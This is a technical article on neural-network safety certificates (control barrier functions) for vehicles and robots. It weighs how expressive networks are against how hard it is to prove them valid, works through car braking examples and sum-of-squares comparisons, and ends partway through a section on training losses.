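# Neural-network safety certificates for robots and vehicles: expressive power against the cost of proof

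## What a safety certificate is and what has to be proved

A safety certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a machine, and the sign of that number shows whether the machine can stay safe from then on. Control engineers write such functions for cars, drones, walking robots and spacecraft. The idea is similar to the Lyapunov function, a kind of generalised energy that engineers have long used to prove that a system comes to rest at a chosen point. A safety certificate instead proves that a system never enters a forbidden region. Both proofs require checking an inequality at each state rather than simulating every possible future. The inequality depends only on where the machine is and which way it is moving at that instant.

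Researchers have recently begun to represent certificates with neural networks, which can take far more complicated shapes than a formula worked out by hand. Training such a network is fairly easy. Proving that it satisfies the inequality everywhere, including between the states in the training data, is much harder, and without that proof the certificate may be wrong.

### State, input and the two conditions

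The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment: positions, speeds, angles. The control input u is whatever the controller can set, such as brake force or motor torque. The dynamics tie the two together, usually in the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the drift (what happens with the input at zero) and g(x) describes how strongly each input pushes on each part of the state. Real brakes and motors have limits, so u has to come from a set U of permitted inputs.

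The safety requirement defines an allowed region, the states where some function h(x) is zero or positive. For collision avoidance, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. A car heading for a wall at motorway speed is still in the allowed region when it is half a metre away, but it can no longer avoid a crash. The certificate b therefore defines a smaller set of states, from which the machine can stay in the allowed region forever. This certified set consists of the states where b(x) ≥ 0. A set is invariant if, under a suitable control, a machine that starts inside it never leaves.

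The certificate is valid if two things hold:

1. The certified set lies inside the allowed region: wherever b(x) ≥ 0, also h(x) ≥ 0.
2. At every state of the certified set, some permitted input u satisfies ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)).

A function that satisfies these conditions is a control barrier function, or CBF. The gradient ∇b lists the slopes of b in each direction of the state, so by the chain rule, the left side of the second condition is the rate at which b changes as the machine moves. The function α on the right is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(b) = γb with a positive constant γ. It limits how fast b may fall, allowing a quick drop deep inside the certified set, only a slow one close to the edge, and none at the edge itself. With α(b) = γb, if b starts at a positive value b₀, it is at least b₀e^(−γt) after time t, a bound that shrinks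 but never reaches zero.

In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) pose the verification problem in almost these words: given the dynamics, the input limits, the allowed region and a network b, decide whether the certified set fits inside the allowed region and whether some control policy makes it invariant. The second part has the form "for every state there is an input". Finding the best permitted input at a fixed state takes little computation, because the rate of change of b is linear in the input u and the search is therefore a small linear problem. Checking every state takes much more, since there are infinitely many states and the certificate is invalid if one of the conditions fails at any of them.

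"Safe set" means the certified set in some papers and the allowed region in others. A few papers also flip the sign of the function, so that negative values mark the good states.

### Why the boundary decides

A machine moves continuously, so it can only leave the certified set by passing through a state where b = 0. If b holds steady or rises at every such state, the machine cannot leave. Mitio Nagumo proved the general result in a 1942 German-language paper, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), gives the modern form, which states that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when the rate of change of b is zero or positive at every boundary state. Nagumo's theorem covers any closed set, smooth or not. It requires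 that from each point of the set one can find other points of the set, a moment later, in almost exactly the direction of motion. This generality matters for neural networks because their certified sets have sharp edges.

Since α(0) = 0, the second condition reduces to Nagumo's condition at the boundary. The values of α further inside don't affect whether the set is invariant. Ames and colleagues make this precise with a converse theorem, which states that if a bounded, closed certified set has a regular boundary and some control law keeps it invariant, then a suitable α exists. A checker can therefore focus on the states with b = 0, which considerably reduces the computation. The converse can fail for unbounded sets, because b may decrease ever faster farther out in the set, so that no α can bound the rate.

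"Regular" means that the gradient of b does not vanish where b = 0. Without this condition, the boundary test can pass even when the state leaves the certified set. For example, if a single state variable x falls at a constant rate, ẋ = −1, and b = x³, then the certified set is x ≥ 0 and x leaves it. But the gradient of b is zero at x = 0, so the rate of change of b, −3x², is also zero there and the test passes. With b = x, the rate of change is −1 and the test correctly fails.

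### A car and a stopped obstacle

Consider a car at distance d from a stopped obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking a. The state is (d, v). The distance shrinks at rate v, and the input u is the acceleration, which cannot go below −a:

ḋ = −v,  v̇ = u,  u ≥ −a

The allowed region is d ≥ 0. The obvious candidate, b = d, fails, although it meets the first condition because its certified set is the allowed region. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the input, so when d = 0 and the car is still moving, b is falling and no braking can immediately stop it falling. No choice of α helps, since α(0) = 0 for every α. Brakes change distance only by changing speed, a delay that control engineers describe by saying that d has relative degree two. Most position requirements on robots also have relative degree two.

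The candidate that works subtracts the stopping distance:

b = d − v²/(2a)

If b ≥ 0, then d is at least v²/(2a), which is never negative, so the first condition holds. For the second, the gradient of b is (1, −v/a), and its rate of change is −v − (v/a)u. Under full braking, u = −a, the two terms cancel and b stays constant. Zero is at least −α(b) whenever b ≥ 0, so full braking is a permitted input that satisfies the second condition at every state in the certified set.

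With a = 6 m/s² and v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), the certificate requires 400/12 = 33.3 metres, which is the shortest distance in which the car can stop. If the car brakes as hard as it can from 30 metres away at that speed, it still reaches the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. The certified set therefore contains every state from which any controller could avoid a collision.

### The safety filter

A certificate is useful at run time as well as on paper. A safety filter is a small program that sits between some other controller, the nominal one, and the motors. At each control step it takes the proposed input u₀ and solves

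minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b·(f + gu) ≥ −α(b) and u in U

At a given moment the state is known, so f, g, b and ∇b are known numbers and the constraint is linear in u. The result is a quadratic program, which is among the easiest optimisation problems to solve. With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has a closed formula. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) reports that controllers of this form have run at 200 to 1,000 steps per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. If u₀ already meets the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. The nominal controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody has analysed.

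For the car, the constraint works out to u ≤ a(α(b)/v − 1). With α(b) = b (γ = 1 per second), a = 6 m/s² and v = 20 m/s it gives these ceilings on acceleration:

| Distance d | Certificate b | Highest acceleration the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |
| 30 m | −3.3 m | −7 m/s² (beyond the brakes) |

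The choice of α determines how early and how hard the car brakes. With γ = 0.5, the filter would already require braking at 2 m/s² from 60 metres. Without α, b could never fall. The constraint would become u ≤ −a, and a moving car would have to brake fully however far it was from an obstacle. Some earlier versions of the theory had this defect, and Ames and colleagues wrote the 2016 paper partly to remove it.

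As the last row of the table shows, the quadratic program may have no solution outside the certified set. If b is valid, a car that starts inside the set never leaves it. Otherwise, the program can have no solution even at a state where b is still positive, and the theory doesn't cover what the software does next. The guarantee therefore comes from the proof that b is valid, and the filter only enforces it. The invariance theorem also assumes that the control law varies smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity). In 2016, Ames and colleagues could show this for their quadratic program without input limits but not with them.

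### Why limits on the input make certificates hard to find

The stopping-distance formula took two lines. Adaptive cruise control helps show how much of that brevity was luck, because the 2016 paper works through that example both with and without limits on the brakes.

The requirement there is a time headway: the distance D to the car in front must be at least 1.8 seconds times the following car's speed v. With unlimited wheel force, b = D − 1.8v is a valid certificate, because b depends directly on speed and braking hard enough can always increase it. In the simulation, the following car starts 150 metres behind a slower one with a target speed of 22 m/s. It keeps its headway throughout, but only with accelerations outside the range that passengers find comfortable. Limiting the force makes this certificate invalid, so the paper derives two new ones. One is cautious and has a fairly simple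 form. The other combines several formulas and is optimal only if rolling resistance is ignored.

Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems*, give the version for a lead car at constant speed. It takes the simple certificate and subtracts the distance lost while the following car brakes to the leader's speed. When the leader's speed and the headway are both zero, it reduces to the earlier d − v²/(2a). The lane-keeping example in the 2016 paper has the same structure for sideways motion. The car may drift at most 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane, and the certificate is the remaining gap minus the sideways stopping distance under the largest permitted lateral acceleration.

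All of these follow a general recipe. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and defines b(x) as the smallest value h takes if the machine starts at x and carries out the manoeuvre from then on. For the car with full braking, this minimum is the distance left at standstill, d − v²/(2a). The survey by Ames and colleagues cites earlier work for the result that the recipe yields a valid CBF under mild conditions. Mesbah and colleagues use a similar method. They take an existing function and add the change they predict in it during the stopping manoeuvre, then test in simulation whether the result prevents an aircraft from stalling.

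The smallest value that h takes can be hard to find. There is a formula for a car on a straight road, but usually none for a drone that has to tilt before it can brake, or an arm with seven joints and a torque limit on each. Without a formula, the filter would have to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient numerically at every step. According to the survey, this gets computationally difficult as the number of state variables grows. Someone also has to guess a good manoeuvre, and a poor guess makes the certified set smaller than it needs to be. In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the design of CBFs for requirements of higher relative degree under input limits an open question. Despite plenty of work since, there is still no general formula.

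### From barrier certificates to neural ones

Nagumo's theorem was rediscovered several times, most famously by Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around 1970. In the 2000s Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and co-authors introduced barrier certificates to prove that a system with a fixed controller never reaches an unsafe set. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer introduced the control version, in which the input is still free and one must show that a safe choice exists. Aaron Ames and his co-authors combined this version with quadratic programs in 2014, and with the relaxed condition involving α it became the standard form.

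None of this answers the question of where b comes from. The first systematic answer was the sum-of-squares (SOS) method. A polynomial that one can write as a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere: x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1², so it is positive for every x, and one need not test a single value to know it. Software can search for such decompositions by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation with reliable solvers. To use this on certificates, one writes both validity conditions as statements that certain polynomials are sums of squares. The first, for example, becomes the demand that

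−b(x) − ε + s(x)h(x)

be a sum of squares, where ε is a small positive number and s is itself a sum of squares. At a state outside the allowed region h is negative, so the term s·h cannot be positive. The whole expression still has to be at least zero, which forces b below −ε. Hence no forbidden state is in the certified set. A similar expression handles the second condition for a fixed polynomial controller.

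The method is attractive because the same computation finds the certificate and proves it. If the solver finds the squares, the certificate is proved for all states at once (up to rounding errors). But the second condition multiplies the unknown b by the unknown multipliers, so searching for both at once is not a convex problem, and people alternate between fixing one and solving for the other. The dynamics, the requirement and the controller must all be polynomials, which excludes the sines and cosines of a turning aircraft unless someone approximates or reformulates them. The problem also grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables. The matrix in the semidefinite program has one row for each monomial up to half the degree of the polynomial, which gives 6 rows for degree four in two variables, 91 for degree four in twelve variables, and 1,820 for degree eight in twelve.

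The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) presents neural certificates as the response to the shortcomings of earlier methods. Designing a certificate by hand takes "a good deal of intuition and luck", and sum-of-squares (SOS) methods are limited to polynomials and scale poorly. A neural control barrier function (CBF) is a trained network used in place of a derived formula.

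### Networks made of flat pieces

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Training adjusts the weights and constants. Much of the work on neural CBFs uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

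Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, passing its sum along unchanged, or off, passing along zero. The states that share a pattern of on and off neurons form a linear piece. Within a piece, the network is a single affine function, a constant plus a weighted sum of the state variables, so its gradient is constant. Pieces meet at corners, where some neuron's sum is exactly zero and the gradient jumps. At a corner, the network therefore has no single gradient to put into the second condition.

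Zhang and colleagues give the example b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), one layer of four neurons can compute it. The function has four linear pieces, one for each quadrant of the plane, and the certified set is a diamond. The number of conceivable on-off patterns doubles with each neuron, so four neurons have 2⁴ = 16, although only four cover any area here. A proof must handle corners separately, because a control input that works on one side of a corner may fail on the other.

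The car certificate makes a good test of what such a function can do. It contains v², a curve, and a ReLU network has only flat pieces. The natural approximation for speeds up to 30 m/s joins the correct stopping distances at 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s with straight lines:

b = d − (5/6)·ReLU(v) − (5/3)·ReLU(v − 10) − (5/3)·ReLU(v − 20)

This network is not a valid certificate, even though it never requires less distance than the exact certificate. Its straight lines run on or above the true curve, by at most about 2 metres. At 19 m/s the slope of the line is 2.5 seconds, so under full braking the required distance shrinks at 2.5 × 6 = 15 m/s while the actual distance shrinks at 19 m/s. On the boundary, b therefore falls at 4 m/s, and the car cannot brake any harder to prevent this. The car is in no danger here, because the exact certificate still covers it, but the proof fails, and for a machine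 without an exact certificate nobody would know whether the failure was harmless. Steeper lines, with slopes of 10/6, 20/6 and 30/6 seconds, pass both conditions, but the network then requires 50 metres at 20 m/s instead of 33.3. More pieces would reduce that distance but give a checker more to go through.

Safety certificates differ in the range of requirements they can represent, how hard they are to learn and how hard they are to prove. Zhang and colleagues credit neural networks with "universal representability" and efficient learning, and treat verification as the open problem. A certificate derived by hand is easy to prove, provided somebody can find it. SOS methods produce the proof along with the certificate, but only for polynomials and only in modest dimensions. A network can represent certificates of nearly any shape, and training it takes little more than sampled states and a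 way to penalise violations at them. The certificate must then be proved separately, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the number of state variables affected the computation this required more than any other factor.

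## What networks can represent, and what approximation does not give

Papers on neural certificates usually justify the choice of a network by the universal approximation theorem. The standard general form comes from Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer of k neurons,

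N(x) = β₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + βₖσ(wₖ·x + θₖ)

where σ is the activation function, each wⱼ is a list of weights, each θⱼ is a threshold (a constant added before the activation) and each βⱼ is an output weight. Take any continuous function F, any closed and bounded region K, and any error ε above zero. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, there are a number k and a choice of weights and thresholds for which |N(x) − F(x)| < ε at every x in K. If σ is a polynomial, there are continuous functions for which no such network exists. The full theorem also admits many activation functions with jumps. ReLU is continuous and not a polynomial, so it qualifies.

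If σ is a polynomial of degree q, then every network of this form is a polynomial of degree at most q, however many neurons it has, so these networks cannot approximate every continuous function. For smooth σ that is not a polynomial, the proof starts with a single input x. The expression [σ((w + h)x + θ) − σ(wx + θ)]/h is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks, it approaches x·σ′(wx + θ), which at w = 0 is x times a constant. Repeating the step produces x², x³ and every higher power, so networks can come arbitrarily close to any polynomial. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded interval, which completes the argument for smooth σ and one input. Further steps extend it to rougher activation functions and to several inputs.

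Since the proof relies on polynomials, universality cannot distinguish networks from the polynomials of the SOS method. Both classes are universal if their size is unlimited. The literature is often unclear about this. In *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite the 1993 theorem to claim that networks can approximate "any arbitrary function", and they criticize SOS for a lack of expressiveness. The theorem covers only continuous functions on bounded regions. If a function jumps from 0 to 1, any continuous network that approximates it must have an error of at least ½ somewhere near the jump.

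### Size, weights and slopes

The theorem gives no value for k. Later work gives rates that depend on the number of state variables d and the smoothness n of the target, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in W^{s,p} norms* (2019) cites the result that a ReLU network with about ε^(−d/n) weights, up to a logarithmic factor, can keep the largest error to ε. With n = 2, halving the error doubles this number of weights for a system with two state variables and multiplies it by 64 for a system with twelve. With n = 1, the factors are 4 and 4,096.

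A network can also use large weights in place of more neurons. The two-neuron network in the proof has output weights of 1/h and −1/h, which grow without limit as the approximation improves. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (Mahan, King and Cloninger, 2020) shows that this happens generally in networks of fixed size when they approach certain functions that they can never equal. For one family that approximates the derivative of the activation function, the weights grow in inverse proportion to the error. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2026) constructs special activation functions with which a network of one fixed size can reach any accuracy. The number of neurons is then a poor measure of how complicated the function is, because all the detail must be in the exact values of the weights.

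The theorem also gives no way to find the network. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". Their proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but it does not imply that training on samples will find them.

The most serious gap for certificates concerns the gradient. The second validity condition contains ∇b, and two functions can be close in value but have very different slopes. Subtracting a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000v) from the car's certificate b = d − v²/(2a), with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, changes the required stopping distance by at most a centimetre. But the ripple's slope reaches 10 seconds, so under braking at 6 m/s² it shifts the rate of change of b by up to 60 m/s in either direction. The rippled function is useless as a certificate, although it is an excellent approximation by the standard of a theorem stated in terms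 of values.

### Approximating a function together with its gradient

Some versions of the theorem also cover derivatives. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved that if the activation function is bounded, not constant and m times continuously differentiable, then one-hidden-layer networks can approximate any m times continuously differentiable function on a closed, bounded region, together with all its derivatives up to order m. The appendix of *Nonlocality and Nonlinearity Implies Universality in Operator Learning* (2023) restates the result for activation functions that may be unbounded, as long as they are smooth enough and not polynomials. The S-shaped sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activation functions meet these conditions for every m.

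Hornik's theorem shows that networks with smooth activations can approximate a function and its derivatives, but it does not cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proves that ReLU networks can also approximate a continuously differentiable function and its first derivatives. The proof uses Hornik's theorem to get a sum of sigmoids close to the target in value and slope, then replaces each sigmoid with a chain of short straight segments. Because a sigmoid's slope changes gradually, the segments match it closely everywhere except at the corners.

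Whether this is good enough for a certificate depends on how much slack the target has. Suppose b* is a continuously differentiable certificate with these properties on a bounded region:

- at every forbidden state, b* is below −δ, for some δ > 0;
- at every state where b* lies between −δ and δ, some permitted input makes b* rise at a rate of at least m > 0.

Let M be the greatest speed at which the state can move, which is the largest length of f + gu. Take a network b whose value is within δ of b* and whose gradient is within m/M of ∇b*. Every forbidden state has b < 0, so the first validity condition holds. At a state with b = 0, b* is between −δ and δ, so some input makes b* rise at rate m or faster. Under the same input, the rate of b differs from that of b* by at most (m/M)·M = m, so b does not fall and the network is valid. The argument also holds at corners, because the gradients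 of all the pieces that meet there are close to ∇b*, and one input works for all of them.

So a smooth certificate with slack m > 0 always has a valid neural approximation. The network must match the certificate more closely as m shrinks, and the argument fails when m = 0.

Matching gradients also takes a larger network than matching values. For a function of d state variables with n orders of smoothness, the bounds in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations with norm constrained ReLU neural networks* (2026) imply that a width proportional to ε^(−(2d+n)/(n−1)) is enough to approximate the function and its first derivatives to within ε, with a limit on the size of the weights. At n = 2, halving the error multiplies this width by 64 for two state variables and by about 67 million for twelve. These are upper bounds, and a well-chosen network may be far smaller. The n − 1 in the exponent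 is more informative, because the bound grows without limit as n approaches 1, so the theorem gives a rate for the gradient only when the function has more than one order of smoothness. The fixed-size construction by Li and colleagues also loses one order of smoothness.

### Whether there is a certificate to approximate

All of this assumes that a suitable b* exists. Converse theorems derive the existence of a certificate from the safety of the system, but the plain converse, that every safe system has a certificate, is false. A system that never moves, ẋ = 0, is safe if its starting states are separate from its unsafe states. One common definition of a barrier certificate, from Prajna and Jadbabaie, requires the function to rise strictly wherever it is zero. Any continuous function that is positive on the starting set and negative on the unsafe set must be zero somewhere in between, but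 its value cannot rise there because the state never changes, so this system has no certificate.

This system is safe, but the slightest drift could carry it from a starting state to an unsafe one. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, excludes such cases by requiring robust safety, which means that for some ε > 0, the system still avoids the unsafe set even if its velocity is off by up to ε at every moment. He proves that every robustly safe system with smooth dynamics has a barrier certificate, provided that the set of safe states is bounded and the starting set and the unsafe set do not touch.

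Ratschan's construction starts from the set S of all states that the system can reach from the starting set under errors of up to ε. Robustness implies that an undisturbed trajectory crosses the boundary of S at most once, and only inwards. For a state near the boundary, ν is the time since the crossing, negative if the crossing is still to come, so it rises by one second per second along every trajectory. Ratschan shows that ν is continuous and then smooths it without losing much of that rate. The smoothed function rises at no less than some fixed positive rate throughout a band of states around its zero level, which leaves room for a network's approximation error.

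Together with Hornik's theorem, this shows that a valid neural certificate exists for a system with a fixed, smooth controller if the controlled system is robustly safe and the safe states are bounded. The certificate may not be very useful, because Ratschan's set S contains the states the system can reach from the chosen starting states, and the system could also be safe from many other starting states.

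When the control input is left free, the existing theorems start from a set already known to be safe. The converse theorem of Ames and colleagues covers bounded sets with a regular boundary. In *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, Mestres and Cortés (2024) give an example of an unbounded set described by two functions, only one of which is a CBF. They list extra conditions under which an unbounded safe set must have a CBF. One of these is that some safe controller keeps trajectories from getting arbitrarily close to the boundary. They also relax the role of α to define an "extended" CBF, which every safe set has.

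Mestres and Cortés also show that a valid CBF can exist without any continuous controller that obeys it. In their example, the certified set is a disc and the permitted inputs form two separate regions. One region contains safe inputs for every state whose first coordinate is at most 2, and the other for every state whose first coordinate is at least 1. Every state therefore has a safe input, and at the boundary that input satisfies the CBF condition strictly. But as the state moves along the boundary from left to right, the controller has to jump from one region to the other. This can happen because the input enters the system nonlinearly. Earlier work they cite shows that it cannot happen when the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u, the set is bounded, the input has no limits, and the condition holds strictly at the boundary.

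### The largest certifiable set

None of these theorems identifies the best set to certify. The classical description uses an optimal control problem. For each state x, let V(x) be the largest value that any permitted control can guarantee for the smallest h along the way. The recipe based on a backup manoeuvre fixes the manoeuvre in advance, whereas V uses the best manoeuvre for each state. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are those from which the machine can stay in the allowed region, so they form the largest certifiable set. V satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, named after two nineteenth-century mathematicians who studied equations of this kind in mechanics:

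min{ h(x) − V(x), max over u in U of ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0

Both terms are at least zero, and at every state at least one of them is zero. If the first is zero, V equals h, and the machine is now at its closest point to danger. If V is smaller than h, the worst moment is still to come, and the second term is zero, so even the best input can only hold V constant. For example, while the car moves towards the obstacle, V = d − v²/(2a) and full braking keeps V constant. Once the car stands still or backs away, V = d.

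In the second case V has no slack. This is true beyond the car example, because from a state on the edge of the largest set, only the best response avoids disaster. The approximation argument with margin m can therefore never apply to V itself wherever the danger lies ahead. To be sure of a valid network, one has to aim at a smaller set and use the excluded states as slack.

V is often not smooth either. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at a constant forward speed s and can shift sideways at a speed of up to c. Let d be its distance from the wall, y its sideways offset from the middle of the wall, and w half the wall's width. It reaches the wall after a time d/s, during which it can shift by at most cd/s, so it can pass if and only if

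b = |y| + (c/s)d − w ≥ 0

With s = 10 m/s, c = 2 m/s and w = 1 m, the states that fail this test form a triangle that reaches 5 metres out from the wall. Its tip lies on the middle line, where passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, and b has a corner all along that line.

No smooth function works here, even a slightly more cautious one that rounds off the tip. Suppose a differentiable b with a regular boundary leaves only a bounded patch in front of the wall uncertified. At the point of the patch farthest from the wall, its edge runs parallel to the wall, so shifting sideways does not change b, while the forward motion lowers it. The second validity condition therefore fails there, whatever the shape of the patch. A differentiable certificate would have to leave uncertified a strip of road extending all the way back from the wall. A ReLU network, however, can represent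 the exact certificate with a handful of neurons. In a related result, Mestres and Cortés report that no single function can prove both safety and arrival at a target if the forbidden region has a bounded, separate part, such as a pillar in the middle of a room.

At a corner of V the gradient does not exist, so V can solve the equation only in a weaker sense, as a viscosity solution. This solution is usually computed on a grid, which soon becomes too large as state variables are added. With 100 values per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion. Some researchers instead train networks to solve the equation approximately, with statistical guarantees on the result.

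### A braking curve made of straight lines

The car example shows how zero slack affects an approximation. Let the certificate be b = d − p(v), where p is a continuous piecewise-linear curve that replaces the true stopping distance v²/(2a). *Simultaneous Neural Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2021) notes that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can reproduce such a curve exactly, with one neuron for each breakpoint. The only approximation error here therefore comes from the choice of p.

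On a piece with slope q, full braking changes b at the rate −v + qa. This is zero or positive only if q ≥ v/a. Now suppose p agrees with the true curve at the ends of the piece, v₁ and v₂. Its slope is

q = (v₂² − v₁²) / (2a(v₂ − v₁)) = (v₁ + v₂)/(2a)

which is the required slope v/a at the midpoint. Below the midpoint the condition holds, and above it the condition fails. The network with three pieces that failed at 19 m/s was an instance of this, and a finer division does not help. At the top of each piece b falls at (v₂ − v₁)/2 under full braking. This rate shrinks as the pieces get shorter, but it is positive for every division, so the condition fails on the upper half of every piece. Both the values and the slopes of these networks converge to those of the perfect certificate, yet every network in the sequence is invalid.

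The repair is to give each piece the slope that its fastest speed requires, v₂/a. The condition then holds along the whole piece, and the curve lies above the true one. For N equal pieces up to a speed v, the required distance at the top is

p(v) = (v²/(2a))·(1 + 1/N)

At 20 m/s with a = 6 m/s², this is 33.3/N metres more than the car needs.

| Pieces up to 20 m/s | Interpolating curve: largest error in distance | Interpolating curve: fastest fall of b at the boundary | Repaired curve: extra distance at 20 m/s |
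|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 m | 5 m/s | 16.7 m |
| 4 | 0.52 m | 2.5 m/s | 8.3 m |
| 20 | 0.02 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.7 m |
| 100 | 0.0008 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.33 m |

With twenty pieces, the interpolating curve is accurate to within about two centimetres but invalid, and repairing it to make it valid raises the maximum error to 1.7 metres. The interpolating curve's error shrinks as 1/N², while the repaired curve's excess shrinks only as 1/N. This loss of one order of accuracy is expected, since a valid curve must have the right slope as well as the right value.

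The repair works because its designer knew in which direction to err. A training procedure that only minimised the distance to the true curve would not favour steeper slopes and would produce something like the interpolating curve. For one variable, the larger certified set justifies the extra pieces. If the stopping distance depended on five variables, such as the speed, the slope of the road, the load, the tyre grip and the steering angle, dividing each into twenty intervals would create 3.2 million cells. A deep network may need far fewer pieces than such a grid, but no theorem here guarantees that it will.

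### Networks against polynomials on one obstacle

Direct comparisons between neural and polynomial certificates are rare, but Zhang and colleagues include one in the appendix of their paper on exact verification. The system is a simplified aircraft with three state variables. It flies at constant speed in two dimensions, steers by changing its heading, and must stay out of a disc of radius 0.2 at the origin. They fixed a nominal controller that turns the heading back towards zero in proportion to its deviation. For the system under this controller, they computed SOS certificates of five different degrees and trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. They recorded the time each took and the volume of the set it certified.

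| Certificate | Time to obtain | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| SOS, degree 2 | 7.36 s | 16.14 |
| SOS, degree 4 | 6.65 s | 13.44 |
| SOS, degree 6 | 19.88 s | 31.36 |
| SOS, degree 8 | 125.10 s | 25.93 |
| SOS, degree 10 | 551.31 s | 19.99 |
| Network, 32 neurons | 262.89 s | 37.76 |

The network certifies the largest set, 20 per cent larger than the best polynomial's, but takes 13 times as long to obtain. Zhang and colleagues present this as an illustration of the advantage of networks, and it is one, though only for a single system with a single controller.

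The polynomial column limits what the table can show about expressive power. The volume falls from 31.36 at degree 6 to 19.99 at degree 10. But every polynomial of degree 6 is also a polynomial of degree 10 whose higher coefficients are zero, so the best certificate of degree 10 must cover at least as much as the best of degree 6. The procedure evidently did not find the best certificate at degree 10. An SOS solver returns some certificate that satisfies the conditions, and that certificate need not cover a large volume unless the user builds volume into the objective. The table therefore measures the search procedures as well as the classes of function, and a different SOS formulation might have closed the gap.

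The same caution applies to the network. Elsewhere in the appendix, a table that gives no unit lists a certified volume of 4.99 for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on the same obstacle task. Such a network can represent everything that the one-layer network can, because two neurons in its second layer can pass the first layer's result through unchanged. If the two tables use the same unit, the more expressive network has about an eighth of the one-layer network's certified volume.

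The times also cover different work. The 262.89 seconds are for training only. For the two-layer network, training took 71 seconds and the proof another 273. An SOS certificate, by contrast, comes with its proof. Edwards (2024) argues for neural methods in his doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*, but credits SOS with turning the search for polynomial Lyapunov functions into a convex problem that computers solve efficiently. His own neural certificates need a separate solver to search for violations, and another round of training whenever it finds one.

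Like neural networks, polynomials can approximate every smooth certificate with slack closely enough to remain valid, because Weierstrass's theorem extends to derivatives. If the dynamics and constraints are polynomial and the region is bounded, a theorem that Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 shows that the resulting strict inequalities have SOS proofs under mild conditions, although the degree may be very high. A single polynomial has no corners, so the vehicle in front of the wall needs a certificate that combines several.

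The other weakness is that the SOS matrix grows quickly with the number of state variables. At degree 10, going from three variables to twelve increases the matrix from 56 rows to 6,188, while the 32-neuron network grows only from 161 parameters to 449. The network remains small and quick to evaluate, but none of the approximation theorems implies that 32 neurons would still be enough for a good certificate in twelve variables.

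## How a certificate is trained and what a low training loss shows

The approximation theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for many certificates, and training searches for them. A designer rewrites the two validity conditions as penalties at sampled states and adds these up to get the loss, which training reduces. Nobody has to label the samples by hand, because the dynamics and the allowed region determine what b must do at each state. This is why Dawson and colleagues call the method self-supervised in their survey.

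### The loss, term by term

The designer draws states at random from the region of interest or lays them out on a grid. The sign of h separates the forbidden states from the allowed ones, and the designer also picks some allowed states that the certified set ought to contain. With [z]₊ short for max(0, z), a typical loss adds three penalties:

- at forbidden states, [b(x) + ε]₊
- at states that ought to be certified, [ε − b(x)]₊
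- at all samples, [ε − ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) − γb(x)]₊

The forbidden-state penalty enforces the first validity condition. The rate penalty, last in the list, enforces the second with α(b) = γb. Each penalty is zero where its condition holds by at least a small margin ε. The designer chooses how much each penalty counts, usually by trial and error. Software then computes how the loss changes with each network weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this on successive small batches of samples.

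In one such step on the three-piece car network, the sampled state is 19 m/s at about 30.8 metres from the obstacle, where b is zero and falls at 4 m/s under full braking. If the loss penalises the rate only near the boundary and leaves out ε and γb, the penalty at this state is 4. Increasing the coefficient of ReLU(v − 10) raises the rate of b by six times as much, so a step of size 0.01 adds 0.06 to the coefficient and cuts the penalty to 3.64. The step also moves the boundary. The network now requires 0.54 metres more distance at 19 m/s, so the sampled state is no longer in the certified set and a different state lies on its edge.

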